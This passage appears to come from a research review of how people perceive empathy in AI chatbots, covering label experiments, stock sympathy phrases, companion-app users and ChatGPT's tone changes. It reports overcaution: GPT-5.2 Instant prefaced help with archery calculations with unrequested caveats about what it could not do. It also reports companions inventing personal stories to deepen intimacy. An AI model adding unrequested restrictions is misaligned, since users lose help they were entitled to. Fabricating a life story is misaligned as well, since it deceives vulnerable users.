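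GPT-4's replies were ahead by 0.83 points when readers did not know who had written them and by 0.38 when they did, so accurate labels removed about half of the advantage. When readers had to choose the better reply, they picked GPT-4's 74% of the time without labels and 62% with them. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. However, the responders were trained for telephone calls, where tone of voice and the chance to ask another question matter. In a supplementary comparison, their written replies were no more compassionate than those of untrained people whom the researchers had selected for writing well.

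In health care, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. Thirteen found a significant advantage in empathy for at least one chatbot, and the two exceptions were both about dermatology. Thirteen studies (not exactly the same ones) had data that the researchers could pool. To combine different rating scales, they used the standardised difference:

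*d* = (average for AI − average for professionals) / standard deviation of the ratings

The pooled value was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. This probability is Φ(0.87 / √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

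Results varied so much between studies that 0.87 is a poor guide to any particular setting. The review attributed an estimated 97% of that variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, mostly a single question. The one study with a validated scale found a difference of only 0.15, though it covered just four patient emails. Reply length may also matter, since in a study of questions to plastic surgeons, brief ChatGPT replies did not score significantly higher than the human ones.

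More importantly for AI companions, every rater was an outside reader, and almost none knew which replies came from AI. Some were patients, but they were judging answers to other people's questions. The pooled figure is therefore good evidence that readers like the wording, but it is not good evidence of how recipients feel.

### When the reply is about the rater's own life

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked the people who received the replies how heard they felt. Participants described a difficult situation they were dealing with, and either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat answered. The researchers varied the label independently of the real source. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary, Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed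 a reply came from AI. When the labels were accurate, the two sources did equally well, so the wording and label effects were about the same size and cancelled each other out. In the physician study, the wording effect was more than three times as large as the label effect.

Participants also reported more hope and less distress after Bing Chat's replies, according to Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy*. So a reply can apparently help someone even if the AI label makes them feel less heard.

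Rubin, Li and colleagues, in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), held the wording constant by using AI to write every reply. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional situation and received a reply labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and less negative after reading them. The result held for short and long replies, different response delays and several language models.

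The label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised shared feeling (affective empathy) or care (motivational empathy), and less for those that emphasised understanding (cognitive empathy). An AI label would therefore weaken "I can see why that hurt" less than "my heart aches for you".

Participants found a reply less empathic when they thought AI had helped its supposed human writer, even though the researchers had not suggested this. When people wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over AI. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot. People who need support right away might choose differently.

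Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the opening study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing to them. Among the final 272 participants, the effect of the AI or human label was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. It was significant for shared feeling and care but not for understanding. Zhao found no significant effect of suspected AI help, though the sample may have been too small to detect one.

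### Live conversations

Each of these experiments used a single reply. *The Illusion of Empathy* covered 155 live conversations about news articles, 96 with a chatbot and 59 between people. Each chatbot message began with "Bot:", so participants could tell whether they were talking to a chatbot or a person. They rated their partner afterwards.

| Rating | Human partner | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| "Genuine empathy" (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 4.04 |
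| Shared my emotions (0 to 4) | 2.37 | 1.62 |
| Understood my point of view (0 to 4) | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| Could identify with the situation in the article (0 to 4) | 2.70 | 2.04 |
| Closeness (1 to 6) | 4.23 | 4.28 |

All the differences in empathy were significant, while closeness was nearly equal. Conversations with chatbots had higher quality ratings in statistical models that accounted for perceived empathy, but this advantage shrank as perceived empathy rose. So a chatbot that seemed unempathetic could still be good to talk to, unlike most people who seemed unempathetic.

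Differences in set-up may explain why the low empathy scores appear to contradict the pooled health studies. The chatbots had instructions to act like a highly empathetic person in one or two sentences at a time, which left little room for the long, validating replies that readers tend to like. Asking whether a partner had "genuine" empathy may also have led people to rate a chatbot lower on principle. No group talked to a chatbot without knowing it was one, so *The Illusion of Empathy* cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the wording.

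Wording seems to have played a part. An automatic classifier based on EPITOME, the coding scheme for written support, found more emotional reactions in the chatbots' messages than in people's (0.52 against 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 2), but much less interpretation of the other person's experience (0.07 against 0.31). GPT-4o also rated the chatbots lower without seeing any labels, which suggests that wording mattered. However, it could identify which participants were chatbots with 61% accuracy, so it may have recognised their style. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and an early 2024 version of GPT-4, and current models may do better.

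### Choosing a human and preferring the AI's reply

In daily life, people usually know whether they are about to talk to a person or a chatbot, and they choose which. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, gave participants this choice, with both options accurately labeled. In three of the four studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as a father's sudden death. Each time, they picked a card from one of two decks, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", then read and rated a reply from that source. In Study 4, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each. Hours later, they received replies to up to two of them.

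| Study | Human replies written by | Chose a human | AI's lead in empathy (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (combined with comfort and connection) |
| 2 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Selected writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Participants chose humans more often, but the AI's replies got higher ratings and made them feel more heard. Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox. But the preference for humans was modest, and about a quarter of the participants in Studies 1 and 4 chose AI most of the time. The AI's lead was also much smaller when the human replies were good, as in Study 3.

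People rated only what they had chosen, so the ratings depended on their choices. In Study 4, a participant might have sent a minor work problem to the AI and a painful family matter to a person, and the family matter may be harder to write a satisfying reply to. The researchers prompted people to recall several kinds of experience but did not have both sources answer the same one. The AI's lead in that study therefore comes from different situations as well as different writers. AI replies also did not reliably score higher than good human replies on connection or authenticity, which are closer to what users miss when they call a chatbot hollow.

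The review *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) concludes that readers rate AI-generated text as more empathic than human-written text, that an AI label lowers the ratings, and that people tend to prefer human empathy even if they have to wait for it. The review draws on *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*.

The advantage in wording may have a fairly mundane explanation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares it to the wisdom of crowds. When many people guess a cow's weight, their average is better than most individual guesses because the errors cancel out. A language model trained on many attempts to comfort someone may similarly smooth away individual people's clumsiness. This would explain why its replies score well one at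 a time, but not why they score lower when people are told they come from a machine.

### Why the label lowers ratings

People may rate AI replies lower because they doubt that a machine can feel or care. If so, the AI label should mostly reduce ratings of shared feeling and concern, and have little effect on ratings of understanding. Rubin and colleagues and Zhao found roughly this pattern. The live conversations also fit, since the chatbots scored 0.75 points below people on shared emotions but only 0.33 below on understanding. Doubt about feelings explains less well why the chatbot label also reduced trust in medical replies. But that experiment compared the chatbot with a physician, and people have reasons to trust a physician's training that are unrelated to feelings.

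Another explanation is that empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort. As the Association for Psychological Science puts it, a friend who listens for an hour gives up time and energy, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing to express concern. On this account, people should see less effort in AI replies. But Wenger and colleagues found that participants saw more effort in them in all four studies, with a difference of 0.78 points on a 5-point scale in Study 2. Participants may have been judging how much work such a text would have taken a person, so this doesn't prove that they thought the AI had tried hard.

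Effort still mattered to them. In Study 2, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with an empathy rating 1.00 higher for human replies and 0.59 higher for AI replies. In Study 1, the more effort people saw in the human replies relative to the AI ones, the more often they chose humans. The missing effort may influence whom people turn to, even if it does not explain how they rate a reply. The lower ratings for people suspected of using AI are consistent with this idea, but they fit doubts about sincerity equally well. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some recipients that a person wrote a reply in twenty seconds and others that the same reply took ten minutes.

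People may also dislike AI or distrust its output, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In that case the label should lower ratings on any subject, mainly among people with a poor opinion of AI. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Osborne and Bailey in which knowing the source reduced people's preference for ChatGPT's advice on subjects that included travel and finance. Cheryl Wakslak, a co-author of the experiment by Yin and colleagues, told Neuroscience News that the label lowered ratings less among people who felt more positive about AI. But general dislike would not explain a larger drop in ratings of shared feeling than in ratings of understanding.

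Doubt that a machine can feel seems to best explain the pattern across kinds of empathy. A general dislike of AI probably adds a smaller penalty to everything. The two attitudes are hard to separate in practice, because someone who thinks a chatbot is only pretending to care has good reason to dislike it.

### Whether the label effect weakens with use

If people mind the AI label partly because chatbots are unfamiliar, those who talk to chatbots every day should mind it less. The 2026 experiments by Festor and colleagues come closest to testing this. The researchers selected relationship advice written by people and GPT-4 that earlier readers had thought most human. They then attributed the texts to people or AI, regardless of who had written them, and asked participants to rate the advice.

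In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the labels had no significant effect on ratings. In the second, with 500, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 on a 5-point scale and of shared emotion from 3.41 to 3.08. It did not significantly change ratings of understanding or motivation to help. Regardless of the label, GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice on everything except shared emotion.

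Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have grown used to friendly AI text, but their data still show a weak effect of the AI label. Two results in the second experiment missed the study's threshold of *p* < 0.01 but met the more common one of 0.05 (*p* = 0.04 for understanding and 0.012 for motivation). In the first experiment, both human and AI texts got lower average ratings on all four measures when labelled as AI than when labelled as human. Many participants had also paid little attention to the label. The researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 because they could not correctly recall their instructions. The effects were clearer when the second experiment repeated the label on every page, with a picture of a person or a robot.

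The choice of texts could also matter, since an AI label may do less harm when the text does not sound like AI. Participants were judging advice written for somebody else, so they had less reason to care whether the writer felt anything for them.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of regular AI use. Festor and colleagues measured attitudes to AI and interest in technology, but not how often people used chatbots. Participants with more positive attitudes gave higher ratings in general, but that doesn't mean the label affected them less. Zhao's replication in late 2025 gives no sign that the effect has declined either, although its sample was too small to show that the effect had grown. Zhao suggests examining whether people's own use of AI changes how they react to suspected AI help.

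Even a comparison of frequent and occasional users could be misleading, because people who never minded the label are more likely to become frequent users. To show that familiarity reduces the penalty, researchers would have to test the same people's reactions to the label before and after they start using an AI companion.

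## Whether formulaic wording makes a chatbot seem less genuine

People rate a reply lower when they know a machine wrote it, but this can't explain why some of a chatbot's replies seem hollow and others don't. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to tell every participant that a chatbot wrote the replies and vary only the wording. In the best experiments of this kind, stock expressions of sympathy made a chatbot seem warmer but less authentic. It is less clear whether people objected because the phrases were stock or because they implied feelings that people don't think a chatbot has.

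### Scripts between people

Many service companies give their staff scripts. In *Can customers detect script usage in service encounters?*, Victorino, Verma and colleagues (2012) showed people videos of hospitality staff serving customers and found that viewers could detect different degrees of scripting.

People don't always mind scripted wording. In *Script Usage in Standardized and Customized Service Encounters*, Victorino, Verma and Wardell (2013) varied the amount of scripting in videos of standardised and customised service. More scripting didn't affect the perceived quality of standardised service, but customised service was rated lowest when it was mostly scripted. Hotel Executive's *Cornell Research Study Advises Judicious Application of Service Scripts* gives hotel check-in as an example of standardised service and help from a concierge as an example of customised service.

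Someone confiding in a chatbot is more like the concierge's guest, since they want an answer that fits their own situation. But the viewers rated quality rather than sincerity, and a scripted concierge may get low ratings simply for failing to deal with the guest's request.

*Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) compared the language of text-message counselling with how the conversations turned out, and identified strategies associated with better outcomes. These are correlations, so counsellors may have written differently partly because a conversation was already going well. Outcomes are also at best indirect evidence of how genuine a reply seems, because a reply can help someone without seeming especially sincere.

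### Stock sympathy from a health chatbot

Seitz (2024), in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, tested stock phrases directly. In Study 1, 355 people imagined having chest pain that spread to their arms and got worse when they breathed or moved. They described the symptoms to a chatbot, mostly by pressing buttons, and it told them that the likeliest cause was muscular tension. Seitz randomly assigned each person to one of four versions, which followed the same script except for three or four added phrases:

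- **Feeling with the user:** "I can well understand your concerns" or "I can empathize well with your situation now"
- **Feeling for the user:** "I am sorry to hear that" or "I feel sorry for you"
- **Offering help:** "I will give my best to help you"
- **No added phrases**

Afterwards, people rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. The warmth items were "warm", "kind" and "friendly". The authenticity items included whether its messages "seemed put-on" and whether it was "play-acting just to please patients". Higher authenticity scores meant that people found the chatbot more authentic.

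Study 2 repeated the experiment with 345 people and a chatbot that had a name, Jan, and a photograph of a male doctor. In Study 3, 361 people watched a seven-minute video of a nearly identical text chat, but they believed that a human physician was writing the replies.

| Added phrases | Study 1 warmth | Study 1 authenticity | Study 2 warmth | Study 2 authenticity | Study 3 (human) warmth | Study 3 (human) authenticity |
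|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.57 | 4.97 | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| Feeling with | 4.91 | 4.42 | 5.06 | 4.19 | 5.59 | 5.20 |
| Feeling for | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.96 | 4.22 | 5.71 | 4.96 |
| Offering help | 4.78 | 4.90 | 5.03 | 4.82 | 5.54 | 5.02 |

All three kinds of phrase made the chatbot seem warmer, but the two that expressed feeling lowered its authenticity rating by 0.75 to 1.02 points, more than they raised its warmth rating. The phrases also made the human physician seem warmer, with no significant effect on authenticity. The plain, nameless chatbot in Study 1 had the highest authenticity rating in the table, above every version of the physician, although the three studies had different participants.

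Offers of help reduced perceived authenticity less, by 0.54 points in Study 1 and a non-significant 0.15 in Study 2. Seitz suggests that the name and photograph may have made the offers seem less out of place or drawn attention away from them. But when Seitz combined the two studies, there was no significant evidence that the name and photograph had changed the effect of the phrases. The effect of offering help is probably small and may not exist. Every version of the chatbot gave the same medical information, whether or not it offered help, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a chatbot that is actually more useful.

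### How the gain and the loss cancel out

Seitz also estimated how warmth and authenticity affected people's intention to use the chatbot again. The method, mediation analysis, splits an effect into paths and multiplies the steps along each one. In Study 1, the "feeling with" phrases raised warmth by 0.68 points. Each extra point of warmth went with 0.36 points more trust, and each extra point of trust with 0.87 points more intention to use the chatbot. The path through authenticity has the same structure:

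through warmth: 0.68 × 0.36 × 0.87 ≈ +0.21

through authenticity: −1.02 × 0.28 × 0.87 ≈ −0.25

People trusted the sympathetic chatbot somewhat more because it seemed warmer, but this was offset by about as much distrust because it seemed to be putting on an act. Overall, they trusted it about as much as the plain chatbot and were about as willing to use it.

| Added phrases | Study 1, through warmth | Study 1, through authenticity | Study 2, through warmth | Study 2, through authenticity |
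|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling with | +0.21 | −0.25 | +0.20 | −0.17 |
| Feeling for | +0.22 | −0.22 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Offering help | +0.17 | −0.13 | +0.18 | −0.03 (not significant) |

The first step of each path is the most reliable because Seitz assigned the phrases at random. The later steps are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, and someone who likes health chatbots in general will probably rate warmth, authenticity and trust highly. When Seitz took such attitudes into account, the link between authenticity and trust weakened from 0.28 to 0.17 in Study 1 and from 0.25 to 0.12 in Study 2.

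Study 3 raises another doubt. The physician's phrases increased warmth without reducing authenticity, so no loss of authenticity offset the gain. They still had no significant overall effect on trust or willingness to use the service. Perhaps a few kind phrases don't matter much to someone who wants to know whether they are having a heart attack.

### Claiming to understand and showing it

Saying "I am sorry to hear that" made a chatbot seem less authentic but not a doctor, even though it is a stock phrase for both. This suggests that stock wording alone was not the problem. Seitz's explanation is that people don't believe a chatbot can feel anything, so a statement of feeling seems fake. Kim, Kim and Chung studied another health chatbot and also found that expressing shared feeling made it seem less authentic.

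The comparison with the physician is imperfect. People in Study 3 watched somebody else's conversation, whereas those in the chatbot studies had their own, and onlookers may be less sensitive to insincerity. The physician also paused before replying and gave only the main diagnosis.

The authenticity questionnaire may have favoured Seitz's explanation too. One of its five items was whether the chatbot "tried to pretend to be something it is not". Anyone who thinks machines have no feelings will mark down a chatbot that expresses sorrow on this item, even if its wording isn't formulaic.

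Seitz compared stock sympathy with no sympathy, but did not test sympathy specific to the patient's problem. Every added phrase would have suited any patient. A chatbot that says "I can well understand your concerns" only claims to understand, while one that says "Pain that gets worse when you breathe would frighten most people" (an invented example) shows some understanding of this patient's problem. This distinction could help explain an apparent conflict with the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, in which an AI label did little harm to replies that emphasised understanding. Those were full replies to something the participant had described, whereas Seitz's chatbot only said that it understood. Seitz suggests that sympathy might seem more authentic if a chatbot expressed it only after correctly recognising the user's emotion.

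### Replika users who complained of scripts

Users of companion apps complain about scripts, but it is hard to tell how often. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, analysed the Reddit forum r/Replika from March 2017 to 1 January 2021. From about 158,000 posts and comments, they selected 14,081 that contained words associated with faults or intimacy. "Scripted" appeared 1,378 times, behind only "I love" (1,597) and "relationship" (1,487).

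This ranking is a poor guide to how common the complaint was, because "scripted" was one of the words Vidler and Middleweek had searched for. The 1,378 mentions are equivalent to less than 1% of all 158,000 posts and comments. Some may not have been complaints, because the software looked for the letters anywhere in the text and would have counted praise for an "unscripted" reply. It would also have missed users who made the same complaint in words that were not on the list. They did not measure how often either error occurred.

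Vidler and Middleweek also used a program that scores the emotional tone of words from −1 to +1. The 2,868 records about language problems averaged +0.07, which is slightly positive, but they covered nonsense and wrong pronouns as well as scripted replies, so the figure is not specific to scripts. Posts that mentioned both intimacy and a fault scored higher (+0.080) than those that mentioned only a fault (+0.055), and Vidler and Middleweek base their argument that users felt love and disappointment together partly on this difference. That may well be true of many users, but the program would tend to produce this result anyway because it counts words such as "love" as positive.

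Replika also used very different technology when it launched, mostly scripts and retrieval models, so users who called it scripted were often literally right. Vidler and Middleweek report that the app sometimes fell back on pre-programmed phrases when it malfunctioned. Their data are therefore better evidence that users noticed real scripts than that formulaic wording from a language model bothers people in the same way.

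### Generated replies that still seem scripted

Some people find newer chatbots scripted, even when the software generates every sentence from scratch. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a large US technology company discussed a stressful situation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. It asked them 11 questions in a fixed order to help them see the situation differently. The researchers had instructed it to acknowledge what people wrote and to avoid repeating phrases.

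One participant felt that the chatbot "wanted to ask certain questions as opposed to engage in conversation". Another called the interaction "not human" because it seemed to follow a script, and a third was annoyed at being asked questions they had already answered. The chatbot's wording varied, so these people were probably reacting to the fixed order of the steps.

Other participants liked that order. One compared the session to journaling, "but more structured", and said it had made them calmer. Average stress about the situation fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, but there was no comparison group, and writing about the problem for 20 minutes might have reduced it as much.

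Participants also disagreed about the chatbot's empathy. One wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", and another that the chatbot was "trying too hard". A third found a message "kind" despite knowing it was automated, and a fourth could tell it was a bot but felt it was "trying to be understanding". Bhattacharjee and colleagues think people's existing beliefs about AI explain much of this difference. But they did not ask about those beliefs, and each conversation was worded differently, so some participants may have received better replies.

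### Predictable companions

Predictability seems to matter more in long relationships with a chatbot. Zhang and Li (2025), in *The Real Her?*, interviewed 14 Chinese women who were in romantic or intimate relationships with AI companions. Two of them said they could anticipate what their companion would say next. One, who had used an AI companion for a year, complained that it was always in "service mode" and would never challenge her. The other, who had used one for two years, found the conversations flat but also said, "I feel supported even when I know it's just a programmed response."

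Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, interviewed 18 users and concluded that people increasingly notice generic or repetitive replies as they confide more. One chatbot advised a lonely user to look for more people, "but then there was no one with me". This standard advice is reasonable for many lonely people, but here it showed that the chatbot had not grasped the user's situation. Finding a companion robotic does not necessarily make people want to leave it. Another user said that some replies were "what I get from robots", yet felt that Replika was "enough" and saw little need for friends.

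Yuan and colleagues also found that predictable replies made some users feel safe enough to open up. A friend might be shocked by a confession or repeat it to others, but the companion will respond as it always does. The same predictability can be dull for someone who wants a conversation.

These interviews show that long-term users can tire of predictable replies, but not how many do. People who got bored early may have stopped using their companions and never volunteered for an interview. Participants also described their past feelings from memory, so the replies may have seemed just as predictable to them at the start.

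### Remembered details and personal stories

A reply that uses a detail from an earlier conversation can make a chatbot seem more genuine. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. When one woman's companion suddenly mentioned small details from days earlier, she felt that he had "genuinely remembered" them and cared about her. Another woman grew more attached as her companion learned about her, until it became "more than a tool". Tagesson and Stenseke had similarly suggested that concern would seem more genuine if it were tailored to one person.

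Forgetting what users have said does similar damage. One of Zhang and Li's participants said it was "like starting over every time". Vidler and Middleweek describe Replika users whose companions kept asking about relatives who had died. "How is your mother?" may be a kind question the first time, but it is painful when the user has already told the companion that she died.

A reply can mention a remembered detail and still be formulaic. Software could store "presentation on Friday" and insert it into "I've been thinking about your ___. How are you feeling about it?" The message would refer to the user's life and might well seem caring, even though every user received the same message apart from that detail. ELIZA did something similar with the user's own words in 1966.

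Personal stories can also make a companion seem more real, but a chatbot has to invent them. In Chen and Hiniker's study, one companion said it was autistic, like its user, and that its family had disliked this. Another recommended a nearby restaurant to a lonely traveller and said he had eaten there on a business trip. She knew the story was invented but still felt less lonely. Chen and Hiniker regard such behaviour as manufactured intimacy that serves the company's interests. Everyone they interviewed had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, so the sample probably excluded people who found these claims absurd.

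Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) found benefits among more ordinary users in *Dialoging Resonance*. They had 372 people talk to a chatbot about films and COVID-19. Depending on the group, the chatbot shared only facts, facts and opinions, or facts, opinions and emotions, or it matched how much the user disclosed. The emotional version might say, for example, that it was "too scared" to watch horror films. People enjoyed talking to this version more, found it warmer and were more willing to accept its recommendations.

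This seems to contradict Seitz, but both experiments found that emotional language made the chatbot seem warmer, and a chatbot can seem warm without seeming sincere. Users might enjoy a chatbot's claim to fear horror films as play, but they have more reason to care whether it is sincere when they think they may be seriously ill. Liang and colleagues' chatbot also responded to what the user had just written before adding its prepared remark, which could have made the remark seem less scripted.

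### From one reply to many

Readers of single replies like the template, and some long-term users tire of predictable replies. Both can be true, because a single reply cannot reveal a pattern. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, 83% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies followed the full template, compared with 40% of the psychology graduates'. If each reply were independent of the others, the chance that five in a row would all follow it is

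GPT-4 Turbo: 0.83⁵ ≈ 39%

psychology graduates: 0.40⁵ ≈ 1%

After five replies, a user of the chatbot has a fair chance of having seen the same sequence in every one. The odds would be different in a continuous conversation, because each reply depends on what came before.

In a longer study, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 52 people from a university in Singapore spend one working week chatting with ChatGPT as a friend and another writing a journal, in random order. Each evening's session lasted at least five minutes. On the PETS questionnaire, they rated AI an average of 67.80 out of 100 after the week of chatting and 51.62 after the week of journaling. The study compared chatting with journaling, so it doesn't directly test whether formulaic wording makes a chatbot seem less genuine.

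People rated AI as more empathic after a week of talking to it than after a week of writing alone. The study did not test the effect of formulaic wording, because everyone gave ChatGPT the same opening instruction and nobody used a version that wrote differently. Ho and colleagues also gave participants the questionnaire only at the end of each week, so perceived empathy could have risen steadily over the five evenings, or risen early and then fallen. The item closest to sincerity was a rating from "fake" to "natural". It was part of a measure of human-likeness, which did not differ significantly between the two weeks.

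In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people to use one of four versions of a companion for several months and tell all of them that it is an AI. Two versions could use the same stock phrases, one in the usual order and one in a varied order. The other two could refer to the user's particular situation, again in a fixed or a varied order. The researchers would have to keep the advice, the length of replies and the companion's memory as similar as possible, or a difference in usefulness could look like a difference in sincerity. Each week, users would rate whether the companion's concern seemed sincere and, separately, whether the companion pretended to be something it was not.

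To analyse the effect of a fixed order, for example, the researchers could estimate

genuineness = *a* + *bF* + *ct* + *dFt*

where *F* is 1 for a fixed order and 0 for a varied one, and *t* is the number of weeks of use. The immediate effect of the fixed order is *b*. The change that happens with any version, for instance because the novelty wears off, is *c*. The extra change each week from seeing the same order again is *d*. If *b* were −0.1 and *d* were −0.15 on a seven-point scale (invented values), the two versions would be almost level on the first day, but after eight weeks the fixed order would be 1.3 points behind.

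The researchers would also need to follow up everyone who stopped using the companion. If the people most irritated by the repetition left in the third week, the average rating from the remaining users could rise even if almost everyone came to find the companion less genuine.

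## How users react to clinical tone and safety wording

People use the word "clinical" for two nearly opposite faults. One is detached formality. A user who describes a bad day after their manager moved a presentation might get the reply "You may wish to request an extension", which is sound advice but ignores the bad day. The other is unrequested soothing, such as "First, take a breath. You're not weak for nodding." When the user hasn't mentioned feeling panicky or weak, this treats them as a patient.

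A developer who adds sympathy to fix the first problem can easily cause the second. ChatGPT users complained about both between August 2025 and March 2026, and OpenAI documented its response on its own pages.

### GPT-5 and the complaint of coldness

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older models, including the previous default, GPT-4o. *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025) collected reactions from X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Many users praised the new model, but others called it "mechanical", "rigid" and "somewhat condescending". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who missed the "warmth and understanding" of GPT-4o, which they said had helped them through anxiety and depression. The post had 10,000 upvotes at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so it shows that some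 people minded a great deal but not how common the feeling was.

OpenAI reacted within days, restoring GPT-4o for all paying users by 12 August, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised a personality warmer than GPT-5's but not as "annoying (to most users)" as GPT-4o's (Griffin, 2025, *OpenAI says it is updating ChatGPT's personality as users rage*). The update came on 15 August. The release notes say GPT-5 had seemed "too reserved and professional" and would now add small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or "Great start", or briefly recognise the user's circumstances where relevant. OpenAI found no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests.

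These remedies are quite different because a chatbot has to use what someone wrote to recognise their circumstances, while "Good question" fits any question and could soon become another stock phrase. The warmer version of GPT-5 also met with a backlash, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

### GPT-5.2 and "you're not broken"

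By March 2026, OpenAI was responding to complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model, the company conceded that the older model's tone could feel "cringe" and overbearing, and that the model made unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. OpenAI wanted to reduce phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

A counsellor might say this to someone having a panic attack. In October 2025, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to notice signs of distress and respond in language that "feels supportive and grounding". This style may have spread to conversations in which nobody was distressed, but that is a guess, since OpenAI has not given a cause.

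In one of the announcement's comparisons of the two models, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The user had not suggested they were broken, and the denial could well give them the idea. GPT-5.3 Instant began by noting that many people struggle with dating there, including "smart, attractive, socially capable people", and that there usually isn't anything wrong with them.

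The new reply still reassures the user before explaining anything, and later adds "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure", though OpenAI describes it as going straight to the answer. The improvement is narrower than OpenAI suggests, because the main change is that the reply opens with a general remark the user can apply to themselves or ignore, instead of a judgment of the user. The new reply also lists what the user tends to want from a relationship, which some people would find as presumptuous as the old opening.

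Another pair of replies shows the detached kind of clinical tone. A user asked for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long explanation of what it could not do, in case the user wanted to hit a real target, and ended by asking whether the calculations were for a game, a story, physics or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help and asked about the bow and the distance. The older replies in both pairs are based on a guess about the user, that they feel broken in the first pair and that they might be dangerous in this one.

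OpenAI chose these examples itself, and its announcement gives percentages for the reduction in factual errors but no measurements of tone. The pairs therefore show what the company was trying to change, but not how often it succeeded. OpenAI also says ChatGPT can still sound stilted or overly literal in languages such as Japanese and Korean, so users of those languages may have more reason to complain about stiffness than about too much soothing.

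### Later changes to ChatGPT's tone

GPT-5.3 was one of many adjustments. The table gives the main ones after August 2025, as OpenAI described them.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | More conversational, with new style presets such as Friendly and Professional |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at fitting its tone to the context |
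| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | "More measured and grounded in tone" |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, moralising preambles and dramatic phrases |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More direct, with fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and emojis |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation, with fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |
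| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Better at adapting when users push back, with less templated formatting |

In early 2026, OpenAI made the same model more conversational and then, 19 days later, more measured. These goals are compatible, but the short gap suggests that the company found them hard to balance. The January change was to the system prompt, so it needed no new training.

With the May reduction in follow-up questions, people who use ChatGPT as a companion might see fewer closing offers, but also fewer questions that show an interest in them. OpenAI does not explain which questions it considers unnecessary.

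When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT in October 2026, its notes described new visual and interactive formats but no change of tone. OpenAI lets users adjust some aspects of style, including warmth.

### Whether newer models scored lower on empathy

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and many said newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim on OpenAI's GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

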